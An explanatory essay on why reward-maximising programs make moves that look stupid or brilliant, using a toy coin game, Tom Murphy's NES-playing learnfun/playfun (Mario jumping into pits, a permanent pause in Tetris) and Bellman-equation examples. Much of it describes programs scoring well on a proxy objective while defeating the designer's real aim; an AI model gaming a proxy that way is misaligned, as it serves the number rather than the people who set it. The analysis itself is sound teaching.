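# Why simple utility maximisers make moves that look stupid, and why some of those moves turn out brilliant

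## What is a simple utility maximiser, and what is a bad-weird move?

A utility maximiser is a program that makes whichever move it expects to add the most to some number, called its objective. Economists and philosophers call this number utility, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical signal) call it reward. "Simple" here means that the objective has few parts, such as a count of points, and that the program only tries to make it as large as possible. Such programs play board games and video games, and people who watch them often see moves that no sensible person would make, some of which lose the game and some of which win it.

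An early informal discussion of the pattern took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where a user called Dr_Manhattan posted a link on 12 April 2013 under the title *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*. The link led to a video about a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program's generic method for playing Nintendo games automatically. The program gets its objective from "a short recording of a player's inputs", as The Daily Dot quoted Murphy.

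Readers of the post wondered whether this counted as research on "friendly AI", a term then common on the forum for AI whose goals are good for people. When one of them asked what was friendly about it, another commenter replied "Nothing", but said the program was useful as an answer to anyone who says "But my AI wouldn't do a stupid thing like that".

In that reply, the commenter claimed that a simple maximiser will do "things you don't even think about because to a human, they're obviously stupid", and that this is more likely the simpler and more elegant the design is. The commenter also claimed that the same program will do things that look brilliant for exactly the same reason, because finding the brilliant move meant first doing something stupid, like jumping at an enemy. A closing bracket adds that the real utility of each game differs in certain ways from the simple one the program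 got from scoring, and "it's these differences that create the bad-weird moves".

The commenter's two claims are somewhat in tension. If a gap between two utilities creates the bad moves, they can't have exactly the same cause as the brilliant ones, which are presumably good by both utilities. The commenter may have been writing fast, but each claim is right about something, and a very small game is enough to show what.

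### How a maximiser chooses a move

In a one-player game, a figure stands at a fork with one coin. The player's aim is to get the figure home alive with as many coins as possible. One path leads straight home and has two coins on it. The other leads through a gate that costs one coin to pass. Behind the gate is a chest containing five coins, and one further move empties the chest and takes the figure home by a back way.

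Suppose a programmer writes a program to play this game and has it make the number on the coin counter as large as possible, rather than writing out the whole aim. This is a natural choice, because a player who ends with a lot of coins has usually played well. The coin count is then a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the designer wants but can differ from it.

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In this game, that means where the figure stands, what it carries and whether the chest is still full. An action is a move the rules allow in that state. After each action the program receives a reward, which in this game is the change in the coin counter, so the path brings +2 and the gate brings −1.

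The program maximises the return, which is the total reward from now until the end of the game. Designers usually make later rewards count for a little less by multiplying them by a factor below one for each move of delay. This is partly because later rewards are less certain and partly because the plain total could grow without limit in a game that never ends. The factor here is 0.9.

One more term is needed. The continuation value of a position is the return that the program expects from there on, if it keeps choosing in the same way. The figure at home has a continuation value of 0, because the game is over. The figure behind the gate has a continuation value of 5, because the chest is one move away. A move's score is then

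score = reward now + 0.9 × continuation value of the position it leads to

This gives 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 for the path and −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 for the gate, so the program takes the gate. Someone who watches only that move sees it give away a coin instead of collecting two visible ones.

If the chest held ten coins half the time and nothing the other half, the average would still be five and the score would still be 3.5, so the program would still pay. Half the time it would get nothing in return. This would look like a blunder, even though paying was the right choice by the program's own objective. The outcome of a single game is therefore a poor guide to whether a move was a mistake.

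The most direct way to get the 5 is lookahead, also called search. The program tries future moves in a model or a copy of the game, notes what happens, and returns to its starting position before choosing a real move. Looking two moves ahead is enough to find the chest, but if the program looks only one move ahead, it compares +2 with −1 and takes the path.

Real games are much too long to try out to the end, so the program stops after some number of moves and uses an estimate in place of the rest. The textbook chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches by something like the advantage in pieces, and works backwards to the move that leads to the best one. In other programs, the estimate is learned from a great many earlier games. Either kind of estimate can be wrong, and the program will still use it to choose a move.

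(Some agents use no lookahead at all when they play. Training has made them likelier to repeat whatever led to high returns in the past, and they choose from habit, so to speak. For them the formula describes roughly what the training pushes towards. It isn't a sum that the program does before each move.)

The move prior is the probability that a program gives each move before it looks ahead. Programs often learn it from human games. Suppose that in 100 recorded plays of this game, people took the path 95 times and the gate 5 times. A program with that prior and little time will spend most of its lookahead on the path and may never try the gate. The simplest kind of maximiser has no move prior and tries any move the rules allow.

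### Where the pit comes in

So far the program has played well. Now we add a pit next to the fork, with four coins hanging over it. If the figure jumps, it will collect the coins, fall in and die, which ends the game.

The score for jumping is 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4, which beats the gate's 3.5, so the program jumps. The calculation is correct. Dying doesn't lower the counter, and the figure earns nothing more whether it is dead or safe at home. The choice therefore depends only on the coins collected on the way, which score higher on the way to the pit.

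Nobody jumped into the pit in the hundred human games, and probably nobody weighed the move and decided against it. People discard a move like that before scoring it, which is what the 2013 commenter described as things a person doesn't even think about. The program has no such filter, so it scores jumping into the pit as it does any other move.

In this example, the claim that the foolish and the brilliant moves have the same source seems right, or at least half right. The program considers both the gate and the pit because nothing ruled them out beforehand. A program that looked only at moves people make at least one time in ten would never jump into the pit, but it would also never find the chest, and would go home by the path with its two coins.

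The program considers both the gate and the pit, and both are good moves by the coin counter, but only the gate also serves the real aim of the game. If the designer had taken ten coins off the counter for a death, jumping into the pit would score −6, and the same program with the same lookahead would go back to the gate. So the gap between the program's utility and the game's own creates the bad move, as the commenter wrote, but plays no part in the good one. Read this way, the two claims are compatible, because one is about which moves the program looks at and the other is about how it scores them.

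The remark that simpler designs go wrong more often is harder to accept as it stands. In chess, an objective of 1 for a win, half a point for a draw and 0 for a loss is about as simple as an objective can get, yet it covers every possible result. Simplicity seems to do harm only when the objective leaves out part of what people want. The commenter was looking at objectives drawn from game scores, which often do leave something out. The remark was also a passing comment under a link to a funny video, prompted by one program, so it's better to treat it as a hypothesis than a finding.

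### Stupid by whose standard?

The idea that a foolish-looking move may be a competent step towards something else has outlasted the thread. It is the main point of *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its example is an AI whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. Yudkowsky and Soares report that many people can't help hearing this as a claim that the AI is stupid. They reply that a person can drive very well and still not want to go to any of the places you care about.

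The jump into the pit fits that description. It looks stupid to somebody who wants the figure to get home, but it is the best available move for a program that counts coins.

However, an odd move does not prove that a program is skilfully pursuing an unusual objective. In the cube example, we stipulate both the objective and the competence, but an observer of a real program often has to guess at both. If a figure ends up at the bottom of a pit, the program may have been pursuing something other than survival, or it may have misjudged the width of the pit. In the LessWrong thread, another participant attributed some of the program's poor play to a search that did not look far enough ahead, which is a fault whatever the program's objective. Using a single phrase for all the odd moves would hide the difference between skilful pursuit of another objective and a mistake.

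It helps to hold each move up against both standards, the program's objective and the thing people care about. An odd-looking move can then be any of the following:

- A sacrifice costs something now and gains more later by the standard people care about. Paying at the gate to reach a full chest is one.
- A bad-weird move, to keep the 2013 phrase, scores well under the program's objective and badly by the real aim of the game, and the gap between the two is what produces it. The jump into the pit is one.
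- A search error is poor even by the program's own objective, because the lookahead or the estimates were wrong. If somebody had emptied the chest and the program's estimate still put five coins in it, the program would pay at the gate and end up with −1 where the path offered 2.
- An indifferent move looks wasteful to people but scores the same as the alternatives. If the figure can go through the gate backwards at no extra cost, the coin count comes out the same, and which way it walks may depend on nothing more than the order in which the program lists its moves.

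Three of these four cases involve the gate. They would look much the same to someone standing at the fork, who would see a figure hand over a coin for no visible reason. To identify the kind of move, the observer would need to know what the program was counting and what was actually behind the gate.

The kinds can also overlap. A program with a bad proxy and a short lookahead may jump into a pit because of both. A search error can also win by luck, and people will then probably call it brilliant.

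In this toy game, the same mechanism produces every kind of move on the list. The program scores each move by what it brings now plus what should follow, then plays the move with the highest score. Sacrifices and bad-weird moves follow directly from this rule. Search errors occur when the numbers are wrong, and indifferent moves occur when the top scores tie. But the game was made up to be tidy, with three moves and a designer who left out exactly one thing. We need to test case by case whether the same mechanism explains the odd moves of real programs in games that nobody arranged for the purpose, and Murphy's program is a good place to start.

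## How did one program come to jump into pits and also find expert tricks?

Murphy's method for playing Nintendo games uses two programs. Learnfun derives an objective from a recording of a person playing, and playfun looks for button presses that raise that objective. Murphy published the work on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for spoof research, with a notice that it was entirely real, and he put the source code online. The results come from his own runs on a desktop computer, often one per game, so we can't use them to estimate how often any behaviour occurs. But the paper describes the programs in enough detail to trace most of the odd moves to a particular part of the method.

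### How learnfun gets an objective from a recording

The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games tend to keep each important fact in the same place throughout. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one byte holds the number of lives, another the world, and another the level within that world. Murphy runs the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can copy the whole memory at every frame, about 60 times a second. Learnfun uses only these copies, not the picture or the sound, and it relies on the assumption that winning always consists of some value in memory going up.

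Often no single byte tracks the player's progress. For example, the level byte falls from 4 to 1 when the player moves from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2. Lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary, solves this by comparing the first entries and going on to the second only if the first are equal. With pairs written as (world, level), it ranks (2, 1) above (1, 4).

In learnfun, an ordering is a list of memory locations with the most important first. The program builds the list one location at a time, comparing neighbouring snapshots of memory that have equal values at every location already on the list. A new location can join the end if its value never falls between two such snapshots and rises at least once. If several locations qualify, learnfun picks one at random, and it stops when none does.

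Suppose a game had only two bytes, a level and a position within the level, and the recording had only four snapshots:

| Snapshot | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 |

Level can come first in the ordering because it never falls and it rises once, whereas position falls from 60 to 5 between snapshots 2 and 3. Level alone leaves snapshots 1 and 2 tied, and also 3 and 4. Position rises within each pair, so it comes second and breaks the ties. Under the ordering (level, position), every snapshot ranks above the one before.

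A third byte might count lives. A location has to rise at least once to get into any ordering, so this byte is left out unless the player earns an extra life during the recording. If the player starts and finishes with three lives, learnfun can't infer that lives are worth keeping.

Murphy's recording of *Super Mario Bros.* was 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute of play. One ordering that learnfun built from the whole recording uses 43 memory locations, and Murphy doesn't consider it very good. Its value stays flat for long stretches and rises smoothly only between levels, when the player's input has no effect and some timers are probably counting up. Learnfun therefore builds many orderings: 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart. The wide spacing helps because progress isn't steady, and Mario sometimes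 has to step back to get round an obstacle.

Learnfun then weights each ordering by how well it tracks progress through the recording. It lists the distinct values the ordering took, from lowest to highest, and turns each into a fraction based on its place in the list. In the example, the four snapshots get 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The weight is the last snapshot's fraction minus the first's, which is 0.75 here and close to 1 in a long recording with steady progress. An ordering that ends lower than it began gets a weight of 0, so it has no effect.

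playfun maximises a weighted set of learned orderings. It isn't given the game's score directly. The orderings usually include the bytes that store the score, but they also include frame counters and the cursor that keeps the game's place in its music, which rise however badly the game is going. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, on TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns (very fast playthroughs that people build frame by frame in an emulator), Patashu proposed giving less and less weight to any value that always rises. Patashu then noticed that such a counter may stop while the character is dying, when it would be one of the more useful things to watch.

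### How playfun chooses the next ten frames

Playfun also gets a move prior from the recording. Learnfun cuts the player's inputs into 10-frame pieces, which Murphy calls motifs, and counts how often each occurs. Each motif lasts about a sixth of a second, and most of the Mario ones amount to "hold right" or "hold right and jump". Murphy's first attempt had no motifs. It tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and kept the best. Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely changes anything by the next frame.

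Picking the best motif each time worked better, but Mario kept getting killed. Death in this game usually takes a while to arrive. Once Mario has started a jump that is too short for the pit, no button will save him, and the move that doomed him looked fine when the program scored it. Playfun therefore judges a move by what could come after it. It keeps 40 stored sequences of future inputs, called futures, each with a target length of between 50 and 800 frames (roughly 1 to 13 seconds of play), and it repeats the following steps:

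1. Save the complete state of the game.
2. Cut the first 10 frames off each future and treat them as the candidate moves. If some futures start the same way, add random motifs until there are 40 candidates.
3. For each candidate, go back to the saved state and play its 10 frames. From there, play each of the 40 futures to its end, and compare the memory at that point with the memory at the start.
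4. Give the candidate an optimistic score, which counts only the futures in which the objectives went up.
5. Play the candidate with the highest optimistic score for real.
6. Give each future a score of its own, summed over all the candidates with losses included. Throw out the five worst, replace seven more bad ones with altered copies of the best, and add motifs to the end of any future that has become too short.

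For each decision, the program tests 40 candidates against 40 futures, a total of 1,600 trial runs. Murphy's program took about an hour on a good desktop computer to produce 16 seconds of play.

The optimistic score in step 4 explains a lot of what follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program compares two candidate moves across three futures. If it runs at the ghost, the futures end with changes of +6, −10 and −10. If it backs away, they all end with +1. If the program adds up only the gains, running at the ghost scores 6 and backing away scores 3, so it runs at the ghost. An average would have favoured backing away by a wide margin.

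This sounds reckless, but there is a good reason for it. An earlier version of playfun did take the worst outcome into account, and Murphy came to think this was silly, because nothing forces the program to follow a bad sequence once it has found a better one. The emulator is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same state always give the same result. If one future in forty slips past the ghost, the program can keep that future and play it exactly. (The guarantee isn't airtight. A future that pays off after only one candidate can do badly on the summed score in step 6, and the program may then discard it.)

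Playfun uses the optimistic score in place of a continuation value, but it doesn't discount later gains as the formula for the coin game does. It gives a gain at the end of an 800-frame future the same weight as an immediate one, and ignores any gain after that. Losses also don't directly affect which move it chooses, so death lowers a candidate's score only by removing futures that might have ended well.

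### Mario on the coin ledge and in the pit

In level 1-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, a ledge with four coins ends in a wall. The way forward is underneath, among the enemies. In most of the early versions, Mario jumped up, took the coins and stayed there, hopping against the wall until time ran out. The obvious explanation is that the program was greedy and looked only a short way ahead. Coins add to the score, which many orderings contain, and to do better the program would first have had to turn round and go down among the enemies. A few other values also kept rising while Mario was stuck, including the frame counter, the music cursor and the screen's scroll position, which could advance slightly because of a bug in the game.

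Murphy believed this diagnosis and spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing on it. He added a routine that went back several hundred frames and tried to improve on what the program had done. It sometimes swapped left and right in parts of the input, which he hoped would make Mario walk off the ledge. The routine didn't help. He then left the program running with generous settings for about a thousand processor-hours. Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started the game again and got stuck in the same place.

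The fault was in the weights. A bug made learnfun treat each ordering as if it had started from 0, so an ordering that began the recording at 0.9 and ended at 0.8 would have got a weight of 0.8, when learnfun should have switched it off. Some of the worst orderings therefore strongly influenced what counted as progress. Murphy found the mistake only while writing that part of the paper. After he fixed it, Mario jumped up for the coins and almost immediately jumped back down to carry on with the level.

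For weeks, the programmer mistook a fault in the program's objective for a fault in its lookahead, even though he could read every line of the code and had watched the failure many times. After the fix, he thought that a simpler search might be enough and that the orderings and their weights needed improving.

In the same run, Mario finished 1-2 and went on to 1-3, where he immediately jumped into the first pit, which was trivial. Murphy believes the jump really was the best future the program had, because dying there sets Mario back only one screen, the objective doesn't include lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. He adds that 1-3 involves a lot of jumping and probably needs more than 40 futures.

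Most of this fits the way the two programs work. The lives counter has a known location in memory, but the one full-length ordering that Murphy prints for this game leaves it out. The ordering's 43 locations do include the level number. In the two-byte example, a death just after the start of level 2 might do no more than take the pair from (2, 7) back to (2, 5), and the optimistic score would ignore even that small loss. The memory also barely changes while Mario is dying, so the program can detect a death only in futures that run past the restart. Murphy lists this as one reason why the upper limit on a future's length matters.

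Two other games in the paper show similar behaviour. In *Adventure Island*, which is also about running to the right, the hero sometimes jumps into holes, probably for the same reason as Mario. In *Bubble Bobble*, where two small dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles, the dinosaur playfun controls throws away his first lives. Murphy attributes this to the short delay before he reappears, which makes dying look like a fast way to get to the corner of the screen. Together with Mario, these games make the part of the explanation about the objective more believable, though they don't prove it.

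It is less clear how far the objective caused the jump into the pit. One commenter in *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]* took it as a plain case of conflict between two utilities, but Murphy's remark about needing more futures suggests that the search contributed too. Some sequence of jumps would surely have carried Mario across the pit and far into the level. If none of the 40 futures contained it, then jumping into the pit was a poor move even by the program's own objective, and was as much a search error as a bad-weird move. Rerunning the same spot with several hundred futures, and separately with lives added to the objective, would help settle this, but Murphy reports neither test.

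An older program called BisqBot also played *Super Mario Bros.*, and its maker had programmed it to treat moving right as good and dying as bad. According to a reply in the speedrunners' thread that Patashu started, BisqBot got several worlds into the game, while playfun got only as far as 1-3. We'd expect this if the missing penalty for death were playfun's main problem, but another reply pointed out that programs like BisqBot are heavily engineered for one game, so we can't attribute the difference to the penalty alone.

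### Reckless moves that work

In the same game, playfun made what is probably its most admired move. Mario bounces off one Goomba (a small walking enemy) and flies up towards the feet of another. He is too slow to reach the platform he needs, and he is about to hit the second Goomba from below, which should kill him. But the game counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. His jump peaks just before they touch, so he is already falling. The Goomba dies, and the extra bounce lifts Mario onto the platform.

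Playfun took no risk with this move, because it had already played the sequence in the emulator, with the bug included, and the memory was higher in the orderings at the end than at the start. For a person the move would be a gamble, since the timing has to be right to within a few frames. Nothing in either program represents the rule that enemies are dangerous from below. Players infer that rule, and it is slightly wrong here.

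Playfun has a move prior taken from human play, so the first section's suggestion that a maximiser finds brilliant moves because it has nothing to rule out the foolish ones needs some adjusting. The prior covers button presses but ignores the situation. "Hold right and jump" is an ordinary input, and playfun doesn't learn from the recording that people avoid it when a Goomba is overhead or when the jump is too short for the pit. So the prior keeps the program from spending time on useless button combinations, but the program can still try an ordinary input where a person never would.

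The program seems to have found for itself tricks that specialists already knew but most good players didn't. According to the post that opened the LessWrong thread, it had found bugs not commonly known to human players. A speedrunner called Noxxa, replying to Patashu, listed "the Super Mario Bros. reverse stomp and wall jump" among the program's odd tricks, as if everyone on the site would recognise them. Murphy, who had played *Bubble Bobble* all the way through, hadn't known that players could shoot and pop monsters while facing away from them until playfun did it.

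The program also solved one ordinary problem in several ways. Just before the coin ledge in level 1-2, enemies come out of a tight overhang as Mario arrives. In different runs, Mario waited for them, cleared them by kicking turtles from the left, or timed a jump so that he hit his head on the ceiling and landed on a turtle.

The same recklessness has more scope in *Pac-Man*, where the player steers Pac-Man round a maze to eat all the dots while four ghosts chase him. Playfun makes him chase ghosts down corridors and turn straight into them, and they change direction just before he reaches them. At one point he enters a tiny gap between two ghosts to touch a wall, comes out, does it again and survives. Good human players keep away from the ghosts because they can't be certain when the ghosts will turn. Playfun uses the emulator to find out before it commits to a move, so it only has to avoid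 getting close enough for Pac-Man to actually die.

Pac-Man then dies on the first level with 13 dots left. According to Murphy, he had wandered so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures the program considered brought him near one, and with nothing else to aim at, he ran into ghosts. Steering into a ghost had been safe earlier because a future continued past it to a reward. When no future reaches a dot, surviving earns at most an occasional increase in some counter, so a move that keeps Pac-Man alive has little or no advantage over one that kills him.

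A commenter called RobotHero, in *A general technique for automating NES games* (2013), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, suggested that much of the strange behaviour comes from how far ahead the program looks. It looks far enough ahead to dodge a ghost, which takes a second or so, but not to complete a line in *Tetris*. This seems right, though the number of futures it tries must matter too. Pac-Man can cover plenty of ground in 13 seconds, but the program tries only 40 random strings of short motifs, and each is unlikely to steer him through a maze to one distant dot.

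Reach doesn't explain everything. Pac-Man doesn't always eat nearby dots, which Murphy finds hard to explain, and he often reverses in the middle of an empty corridor. Some of this may happen because the program doesn't discount future rewards, so a dot eaten now counts the same as one eaten 10 seconds from now.

### Two pauses

Playfun can pause a game because its motifs happen to include the start button. In *Bubble Bobble* a player has to press start twice to get into the game, so learnfun copied the second press from the recording along with the other inputs.

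In *Bubble Bobble*, when the dinosaur was on his last life and things were going badly, playfun paused the game for about a thousand frames (17 seconds). Then it unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. To a viewer, the program seems to get stuck and then recover for no clear reason.

This happens because the program still repeats its six steps every 10 frames while the game is paused, each time discarding the worst futures and adding new ones. In a thousand frames it completed a hundred rounds with 12 replacements each, so it went through roughly 1,200 new or altered futures while the monsters stood still. Eventually one of these futures led to a good outcome. In the meantime, pausing scored well enough to continue, probably because the music cursor keeps advancing, which registers as a little progress. Murphy suggests it would be simpler to let the program skip a turn, so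 it can look for better futures without pressing anything.

This is an excellent move by the standard of the real game, because it allows more time to search without sacrificing anything a player cares about. People also pause games to think, but they usually do it on purpose.

In *Tetris*, blocks of four squares fall one at a time, a full row disappears, and the player loses when the pile reaches the top. Playfun completed no rows, and Murphy judged its block placement to be worse than random. Just before the block that would have ended the game, Playfun again pressed start to pause the game, and it never unpaused.

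Again playfun had two poor choices and a pause, and the pause looked best. A commenter in *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]* attributed the different outcomes to whether there was a way out to find. The dinosaur wasn't trapped, so each round of pausing gave playfun another chance to find an escape, and eventually it did. In *Tetris* the pile was already at the top, and no sequence of buttons removes a misplaced block, so searching more futures wouldn't have helped. Playfun has no test for whether a position is hopeless or merely difficult. It only compares the candidates it has, and in both games pausing scored best.

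The permanent pause that people remember from the *Tetris* run did no harm, because the game was already lost. The damage came from the ordinary moves that had built the pile. Murphy thinks playfun may have stacked blocks as fast as it could because each landing earns a few points. Completed rows earn more, but if the LessWrong participant who blamed short lookahead was right, playfun didn't search far enough ahead to find those points, and the stacking was a search error.

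The objective may also be flawed. The simplest scoring rule Murphy describes adds up the weights of the orderings that have risen, regardless of how far they rose. If the version he ran on *Tetris* worked that way, a few points for landing a block would have counted the same as a large bonus for completing a row. Longer lookahead alone wouldn't then have stopped the program from stacking blocks, though it would have let it detect that a high pile ends the game. Murphy did notice a little sensible play near the end, probably once the piles in some of the futures began to reach the top of the screen.

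Another participant in the LessWrong thread argued that the program would still have paused the game even if it could look far enough ahead to complete rows. That is true once a position is lost, because the program can still only lose or wait. But a program that completed rows would get into such positions much less often, and might play for a long time before it paused.

### What the later videos added

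Murphy wrote that he meant to keep going, and more videos followed, including one on *Zelda* and *Punch-Out*. In a talk at the Strange Loop conference later that year, he said the method worked on dozens of games without modification and promised new results, some of them "hilariously bad".

*The Legend of Zelda* was one of the failures. Scimeca, in *'Playfun' is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games*, attributes this to the game's aims, which are harder to express in numbers than a score. That is plausible, since players of *Zelda* spend much of their time exploring and turning back, and learnfun measures progress only by bytes that increase. A similar problem had already come up in *The Karate Kid*, where the aim of a fight is to reduce the opponent's health, but learnfun can't represent a number that is supposed to fall.

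*Gradius* went better and is more informative. The player flies a spaceship through heavy fire, and the game displays a score. Scimeca reports that playfun killed itself whenever bullets had it trapped, until it had one life left, and then played very well. He writes that the program apparently understood what was at stake. In *Bubble Bobble*, playfun had also wasted its early lives and played carefully on its last.

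A simpler explanation for the program's caution on its last life requires neither understanding nor a byte for lives. While lives remain, dying puts the ship back in play after a short delay, so futures that include a death can still end with higher numbers than they started with. Losing the last life ends the game. A future that reaches the title screen can make no more progress, and the score and level have probably returned to their starting values, so it adds nothing to the optimistic score. Only the futures in which the ship survives then count. Neither Murphy's paper nor Scimeca's article tests this explanation.

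## When does a maximiser choose a move that costs it something now?

Most maximisers weigh a loss now against a gain later, and for those we can work out how large the gain has to be before they take the loss. Murphy's playfun is an exception because it adds up gains and ignores losses when it picks a move.

The rule follows from the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957. Hahsler, in *MDP*, a set of worked computer examples, writes the equation with the reward attached to the move, which is the form we need. When every move has one certain result, it comes to

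V(s) = the largest value, over all moves a, of r(s, a) + γ × V(s′)

In words, a position is worth as much as its best move. Here s is the present state, s′ is the state the move leads to, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. V is the continuation value, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the coin game. If a move can lead to several states, V(s′) becomes the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

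Now compare a safe move with a costly one. The agent picks the costly move when its total is higher:

r(costly) + γ × V(after costly) > r(safe) + γ × V(after safe)

Moving the rewards to one side and the continuation values to the other gives

γ × [V(after costly) − V(after safe)] > r(safe) − r(costly)

The left side is the discounted gain in continuation value and the right side is the immediate loss. Both are differences between two moves, so a move involves a loss if it brings in less now than the alternative, even if its reward isn't negative. At the gate in the coin game, the gain was 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the loss was 3, so the program paid.

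### A hazard that pays

Suppose a safe step pays 1 and leads to a state worth 10, while a hazard pays −5 and leads to a state worth 20. The choice depends on the discount:

| Discount | Safe step | Hazard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | −5 + 18 = 13 | hazard |
| 0.6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | −5 + 12 = 7 | tie |
| 0.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | −5 + 10 = 5 | safe step |

The immediate loss is 6 and the gain in continuation value is 10, so the switch comes where γ × 10 = 6, at γ = 0.6. The hazard can be seen as an investment in which the agent gives up 6 points now and gets 10 back one move later, a return of about 67%. According to *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a discount factor of γ is equivalent to an interest rate of 1/γ − 1. The hazard's return is higher than the 11% rate for a discount factor of 0.9 but lower than the 100% rate for 0.5.

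A robot with a discount of 1 counts both the −5 and later rewards in full. The University of Chicago course page *Class Meeting 06* is therefore slightly misleading when it describes such a robot as not caring about the short term at all.

The same sum can include chance. Suppose the hazard sometimes kills the figure, ending the game with nothing more to gain. At a discount of 0.9, the total for taking the hazard is −5 + 18p, where p is the probability of survival. This is more than 10 when p is above 5/6. If p is 0.9, the total is 11.2, so the agent takes the hazard.

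### The same sum with a wrong number in it

Suppose next that the 20 comes from a proxy. By the designer's standard, the state beyond the hazard is worth only 2, and all the other numbers are right. At a discount of 0.9, the true total for the hazard is −5 + 0.9 × 2 = −3.2, below the safe step's 10. The agent still takes the hazard, because it calculates with the proxy's 20 and so compares 13 with 10.

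The same mechanism can therefore produce both kinds of move. Taking the hazard is a sacrifice if the state really is worth 20, and a bad-weird move if it is worth 2. The agent does the same arithmetic in both cases, so a designer can't tell which has happened by checking the arithmetic.

The proxy's estimate of 20 can be a few points too high without doing harm, though, because the hazard remains the right choice as long as the state's true value is above about 16.7. An estimate that is too low can make the agent miss a good sacrifice. If the state is worth 20 but the proxy puts it at 15, the hazard scores 8.5 and the agent takes the safe step. Probably nobody will notice the mistake, since a safe step looks sensible.

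With a discount of 0.5, the agent would have avoided the hazard even with the faulty 20. An agent that gives more weight to the future is more willing to accept a loss now for a later gain, whether or not that gain is real.

### A grid with two exits

We chose the continuation values in these examples by hand. A small grid in *Making Complex Decisions* shows how such values arise from the rewards. The grid has four columns and three rows, and we name each square by its column and then its row, counting from the bottom left. The agent starts at (1,1), and there is a wall at (2,2). The game ends when the agent reaches the winning exit at (4,3), worth +1, or the losing exit directly below it at (4,2), worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits the wall or an edge, it stays where it is.

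Every other square carries the same small reward, and the textbook adds up the rewards without discounting. In the basic version the reward is −0.04, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. Changing only this number changes the best way to play. These are the figures in the textbook's third edition:

| Reward per step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | heads for the nearest exit, even the losing one |
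| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to the winning exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the losing one |
| −0.04 | takes a longer and safer route from squares near the losing exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes no risk, even if it has to bump into walls |
| above 0 | avoids both exits |

The distances to the two exits explain the first row. From the start, the losing exit is four moves away and the winning exit is five. The winning exit's reward is 2 higher, so if moves never slipped, the losing exit would become the better choice once the penalty per step exceeded 2. Because moves sometimes slip, the extra step takes more than one attempt on average, which lowers that threshold to about 1.6.

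(The textbook's figure seems to be slightly off for one square. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, uses the same grid and the same thresholds, but has an agent at (3,2), right beside the losing exit, still head for the winning one when the reward is below −1.6284. Solving the equations for that square puts its switch at about −1.65, so Gao's version is right just below the printed threshold and the textbook's is right from −1.65 down.)

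A maximiser will accept an immediate loss with no later gain if every alternative is worse. For example, an agent gives up a point by walking into the losing exit because every other move leads to a state with an even lower continuation value.

Whether the move is a mistake depends on what the step penalty represents. If each step burns fuel that somebody has to pay for, leaving by the nearest exit is the right choice. The move is a mistake if the designer only wanted the agent to hurry, and kept raising the penalty because a small one had worked. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent takes the shortest route to the winning exit, but with a penalty of 2 it heads for the losing one.

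A positive reward has the opposite effect. If a designer gave the agent 0.01 per step for staying alive, without discounting, the agent would never leave, because its total would grow for ever. With a discount of 0.9, staying on the grid for ever is worth only ten times the reward per step. Ignoring slips, an agent next to the winning exit would leave unless the reward per step was more than 0.1.

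Two moves look stranger but are correct by anyone's standard. When the penalty per step is close to zero, an agent at (3,2) repeatedly walks left into the wall. On each attempt it has a one-in-five chance of slipping up or down, out of danger, so escaping takes five attempts on average. Walking up would be quicker, but on each attempt the agent would have a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the losing exit. At the standard penalty of 0.04, an agent at (3,1) takes a seven-move route round the wall to the winning exit instead of the direct three-move route. By Gao's calculation, turning left is only slightly better, scoring 0.651 against 0.632 for the direct route.

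### How far ahead the agent looks

Limiting an agent's lookahead has much the same effect as lowering its discount factor, because both give later rewards less weight. Gao explains that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. An agent facing that chance at every step could expect to collect about ten rewards before it stopped, counting the current one. With a factor of 0.5, it could expect two. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, while a fixed lookahead counts all rewards up to some move and none after it.

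Spreading out the rewards in the hazard example illustrates both. The hazard still gives −5 at first, but the 20 now arrives as 2 points on each of the next ten moves. The safe step still gives 1 at first, and its 10 arrives as 1 point on each of those moves. The hazard starts 6 points behind and gains 1 point per move, so it draws level after six more moves and leads after the seventh. An agent that adds up the rewards from eight moves will choose the hazard, but one that stops at six will choose the safe step.

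If the agent sees all the payments but discounts them, it prefers the hazard only when the discount factor is above about 0.905. At 0.9 it narrowly prefers the safe step, although it took the hazard at that discount factor when the 20 came in one lump. The earlier table held the values of 10 and 20 fixed while the discount factor changed, which is valid only if each arrives all at once on the next move. Usually a lower discount factor also shrinks the continuation values, especially where the rewards come late.

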